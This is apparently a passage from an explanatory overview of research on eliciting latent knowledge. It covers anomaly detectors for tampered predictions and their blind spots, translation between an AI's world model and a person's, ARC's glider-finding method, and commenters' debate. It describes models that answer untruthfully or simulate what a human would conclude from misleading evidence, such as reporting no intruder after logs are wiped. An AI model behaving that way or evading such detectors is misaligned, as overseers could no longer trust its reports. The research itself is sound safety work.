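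The developers need only a set of normal cases that they can trust, not labelled examples of tampering or a dictionary for the AI's concepts. The method also avoids the problem of a reader that has learned what people believe, because the detector compares the AI's workings in one case with its workings in others. However, the detector has to examine the part of the AI that makes predictions. If the developers applied it to a model that answered every question by predicting what its judge would say, it would treat that process as normal and find nothing wrong.

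A simple detector measures how far a new set of activations *h* is from those in the trusted cases:

*D*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ measures how much they vary and which ones vary together. With a single activation, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the activation is usually about 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 gives *D* = 4, and the detector would probably raise an alarm.

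Mallen and colleagues tried this general approach on their quirky models. Given one case where the model was answering truthfully and one where it wasn't, their detector would rate the untruthful one as more unusual about 95% of the time. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later tested many kinds of detector on a range of models and tasks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective on all of them. Johnston and colleagues thought the method might already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that it needed to improve before anyone relied on it for higher-stakes uses.

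Unusual activations can have innocent causes, such as a new lamp in the vault, so a detector that looks for them can raise false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of tampering and raises a false alarm in 10% of normal cases. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, the developers would have to investigate more than 100 alarms for each real case they found, with no easy way to tell which alarm was real.

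The Alignment Research Center hoped to improve on measuring distance by finding a formal explanation of why the AI predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, in terms of how the parts of the network affect one another. A new lamp would change the activations, but the explanation would still account for the prediction. A fake diamond would produce the same prediction in a way the explanation didn't cover. The explanation would have to be less strict than a mathematical proof, because nobody expects to prove much about such a large network. When the Center proposed the idea, it had no practical method for finding these explanations for large networks.

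The trusted cases may also include a few in which somebody had already tampered with the camera, and the detector would then treat that tampering as normal. Some tampering might also use nearly the same mechanism as ordinary events. If a thief got the vault's own machinery to swap the diamond during routine cleaning, for example, the theft could be hard to distinguish from the cleaning.

Even a perfect detector would give the developer less information than an honest answer would. Suppose the Alice model predicts that Alice will say "I'm happy here", and the detector shows that the model didn't reach this prediction in the usual way. The developer would have good reason to investigate, but still wouldn't know whether Alice was frightened, joking or reading from a script.

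## What if the model's concepts have no human counterpart?

Even an honest AI has to put what it knows into words, and people may have no words for some of it. Suppose Alice is coughing because of nanobots, microscopic machines that nobody has heard of. An AI that predicts her health represents the nanobots in detail, because they explain the cough. When her doctor asks what is wrong, the AI answers, "Alice is sick."

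This answer is true, but it leaves out what the doctor most needs to know. The AI could give it without working out what the doctor would find convincing. It may only be translating from a world model that contains nanobots into one that doesn't. Researchers call the difference between the two models a world-model mismatch or an ontology mismatch. In 2021 Christiano described how such a mismatch could also lead to false answers.

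### Translating by way of the evidence

Christiano represents a person's world model with a set *S* of possible histories, each a complete sequence of events. *P* is the probability that she gives to each history *s*, and *O*(*s*) is what she would observe if *s* were true, such as a video. A function called Answer turns a question and her beliefs into a reply in English. If she sees the observation ω and reasons perfectly, her reply to question *q* is

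HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω)).

In words, she works out which histories could have produced what she saw, and answers from those.

The AI has its own histories *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and rule *O*′, but it sees the same videos. To answer as its developers intend, it needs a correspondence *c* that turns its histories into hers. For example, *c* might group particles into objects, or sort plants into trees and shrubs. The AI works out what is happening in its own terms, applies *c*, and then answers:

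IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω))).

Christiano's worry is that the AI will learn a shortcut that doesn't use *c*:

1. It works out what is happening, and what will happen next, in its own terms.
2. It predicts what the camera will show.
3. It works out which of the person's histories would explain that picture.
4. It answers from those histories.

Anything the AI knows at step 1 that doesn't affect the picture is gone by step 3.

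Suppose the doctor's world model gives any patient a 10% chance of being sick. Sick people cough 80% of the time and healthy people 5%. If Alice is coughing, the chance that she is sick is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If she isn't coughing, the chance is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2%.

| What the AI's world model contains | What the camera shows | Chance that Alice is sick, by the shortcut | Answer using *c* |
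|---|---|---|---|
| A cold | Coughing | 64% | Sick |
| Nanobots | Coughing | 64% | Sick |
| Nanobots that also suppress the cough | No coughing | 2% | Sick |

When nanobots cause the cough, both methods omit the cause because the doctor's world model doesn't include nanobots. When the nanobots suppress the cough, the shortcut also gives the wrong answer, even though the AI's own world model shows that Alice is ill.

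The human simulator in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge works the same way. Unlike BAD, the shortcut doesn't consider scores, and the AI doesn't need any other reason to predict people. It uses the doctor's world model only because her questions are about things in that model.

### A wall that only looks solid

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* applies this to a much simpler world, and came out of a week's work with Christiano. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours'. The AI models every cell. The person sees a blurred picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, each showing only how many of the 10¹⁴ cells inside it are alive. She thinks in terms of still life (stable patterns), soup (patterns that keep changing) and gliders (groups of five live cells that travel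 diagonally).

She is using a glider to find out whether a distant area is empty, and has built thick walls of still life to protect it. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its number of live cells constant. The picture doesn't change, so an AI that uses the shortcut reports that the wall is still life, whereas an AI that uses *c* reports soup. She already has the concept of soup, so she could have understood the true answer.

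Even *c* can produce baffling answers. The person has never heard of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and would classify one as soup. The AI might then correctly tell her that a billion gliders are about to come out of some soup, which is practically impossible as she understands soup.

### Why training might find the shortcut

In training, people answer questions about a video after seeing what happened later. An AI that predicts the later footage and reasons from it as they would will get the same answers, unless the footage is misleading. Like the instrumental policy, this shortcut needs few extra bits because it uses only the two world models. The AI has to learn the person's model anyway to understand the questions. The intended method also needs *c*, which may be long.

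Christiano did not think this argument was very solid, because *c* might remove as much complexity elsewhere as it adds. An AI that represents every particle in a room, and can tell which arrangements count as a cat or a cough, already has much of a person's world model and may not need to learn it separately. But people may have arrived at their world model by looking for a simple account of their experience, so its description may already be about as short as possible. Christiano concluded that the shortcut could well be simpler, and that his two-headed method would not fix this.

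A score that penalised uncertainty could favour the intended method. In the table, the shortcut gives its answer about the coughing Alice only 64% confidence, while the AI's own world model makes the answer almost certain. Such a score wouldn't remove the instrumental policy, which would state whatever probability was likely to score best.

Another idea is to require that *c* be consistent over time. Letting time pass in the AI's world model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then letting time pass in the person's model. But *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a useless translation meets this condition. If *c* turns everything into an empty board, the two results always agree, because an empty board stays empty.

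*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already looked for a map between two world models, so that an AI could keep its goals when it replaced one model with the other. The map was meant to make both models predict similar sensory data. This requirement would exclude the empty board but not the shortcut, because the shortcut chooses the person's histories to fit the picture.

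### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also applied its search for explanations, the basis of its anomaly detector, to this problem. The method doesn't require a complete translation. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who don't know the rules of the game and have never seen a glider. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each detects whether its cell is alive.

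Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% × 0.1%). The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it consists of.

They then train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, including this pattern. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and runs the rules of the game for 1,000 steps. It therefore contains gliders, but none of its parts is labeled "glider". To find the gliders, ARC looks for an explanation of why the model's output contains the pattern.

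A first attempt at an explanation treats all cells as independent. Under this assumption, the estimated share of live cells falls to 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The assumption also implies that the sensors are unrelated, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

A better explanation adds gliders, five-cell shapes that move one cell diagonally every four steps. The random starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. Usually nothing gets in a glider's way, so one that passes through A reaches B 100 steps later. This explanation predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is still too low but 40 times what coincidence would produce.

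The scientists can now use the explanation to detect gliders. When B next fires 100 steps after A, they check whether the model's grid contained those five cells and a clear path. If it did, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, something else did. ARC wants to automate the search for the explanation and the check, so the method could work on models too large for anyone to understand. People would only have to supply a regularity in their own observations.

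One difficulty ARC describes is that the explanation covers where gliders come from as well as how they travel, so the detector would probably reject a glider from a glider gun. It would then detect anything unusual, but the scientists wanted it to detect gliders. ARC suggests looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would be the glider rather than its origin, but it isn't sure this will work.

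Every new case also has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live cells. Someone could split the explanation into cases with and without that feature, then drop the part that covers cases with it. The rest would still explain nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the detector would reject every new case. ARC hopes to find a rule that excludes such artificial splits.

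### How different would the concepts be?

The mismatch may be small in practice. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network.

AlphaZero also has concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted some of these as new concepts and used example positions to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better afterwards. So people can learn at least some concepts that originated in a machine. But these were exceptionally good players, and the researchers had kept only concepts that another AI could learn, which were probably easier to teach.

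Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation must exist. They consider a concept that explains the connection between two observations, and set two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the concept's value, neither observation tells her anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the concept's value.

Once the gas in a closed container has settled, its temperature approximately meets both conditions. The temperature can be measured at either end, and once it is known, observing how the molecules move at one end gives almost no further information about how they move at the other.

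Suppose a person's concept meets both conditions. Suppose also that an AI makes the same predictions as the person about the two observations, and that its own concepts fully explain the connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the AI's concepts then determine the value of the person's concept, however strange the AI's concepts are. They also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. An AI could use either observation itself as its "concept", so the guarantee requires that the person's concept can be worked out from either observation alone.

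The guarantee covers concepts like temperature but not the harder examples. Only a tenth of A's firings come with a matching firing at B, so a firing at A alone isn't enough to tell whether a glider has passed. The doctor and the AI make different predictions about Alice's cough because only the AI's predictions account for the nanobots. Even where a translation exists, training may not find it.

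### Is there a fact to report?

Some questions may have no true answer for an AI to translate. The commenter who doubted that there is any single thing Alice is really thinking raised this objection. Alice might be excited about the pay in a job offer and dread the new boss, without having an overall opinion of the offer. The commenter wanted an AI to work out what would be relevant and helpful to say, rather than look for a hidden property of Alice. Friedl and colleagues raise a similar problem. Their theorems assume that people and the AI share the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question's variable matched nothing in the AI's world model.

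Another commenter thought it was cheating for examples of inaccessible information to name the missing thing, as if it must be somewhere in the computer. We can talk about the nanobots only because we invented them. If a concept didn't fit human ways of thinking, nobody could say what was missing. The commenter wanted people to first design a system that represents the things they want to know about. The networks that predicted orbits without containing Newton's law support this objection. But someone else suspected that the most competitive AIs will need concepts that people don't have.

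A third commenter doubted that there are "real" answers, as opposed to answers that are more or less useful for some purpose. Christiano replied that he didn't think anybody had a precise general definition of answering honestly, but that some cases are clear. Suppose someone breaks into a data centre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and removes every trace of the visit. If an AI reports that no one entered, everybody can see that the answer is wrong, and researchers can look for training methods that avoid it.

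The commenter responded that the same sentence might be acceptable if an authorised technician had gone in and the question was about a security breach. But in that case, the person asking could find out what happened with a second question, such as whether anyone at all went in. If an intruder had gone in, an AI that used the shortcut would answer "no" to that question too, because the altered logs show nobody. The commenter accepted that Christiano's distinction could exclude plainly wrong answers, but did not think it was enough to solve alignment.

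Christiano argues that an event people can't understand is a problem only if it has consequences they can understand. The nanobots matter because they might kill Alice or influence her decisions, and people can understand both of those outcomes. He first expected that losing information when translating the model's concepts into human ones would be a severe problem. After more thought, he tentatively concluded that false answers based on misleading evidence were a more important problem.

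He considers nanobots that slightly bias apparently random events in people's brains so that they choose to make more paperclips. Suppose the AI states in advance which outcome of each event would favour paperclips. Of 10,000 events that should be equally likely to go either way, about 5,000 should favour paperclips, with a standard deviation of 50. If 5,300 did, chance would be a very poor explanation, and people could conclude that something was interfering with their decisions, even without knowing how. But they would be relying on the AI to label the outcomes honestly.

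Some harm might take decades to appear. Christiano argues that an AI that deliberately causes such harm, or can prevent it, must be reasoning about the distant consequences, and that people could ask about that reasoning without understanding the nanobots. This argument is more convincing for an AI that plans the harm than for one that causes it through a habit learned in training.

Christiano also suggested that an AI doesn't have to fit everything into human categories. If Alice had a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that would never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" would be a good description, and the AI could explain why. Similarly, it could tell the doctor that Alice is sick from something it can't fully describe, which ordinary tests will miss and which may spread to other patients. The doctor could isolate Alice based on that answer. An AI that used the shortcut couldn't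 give that answer, because its world model for answering questions would contain only ordinary illnesses.
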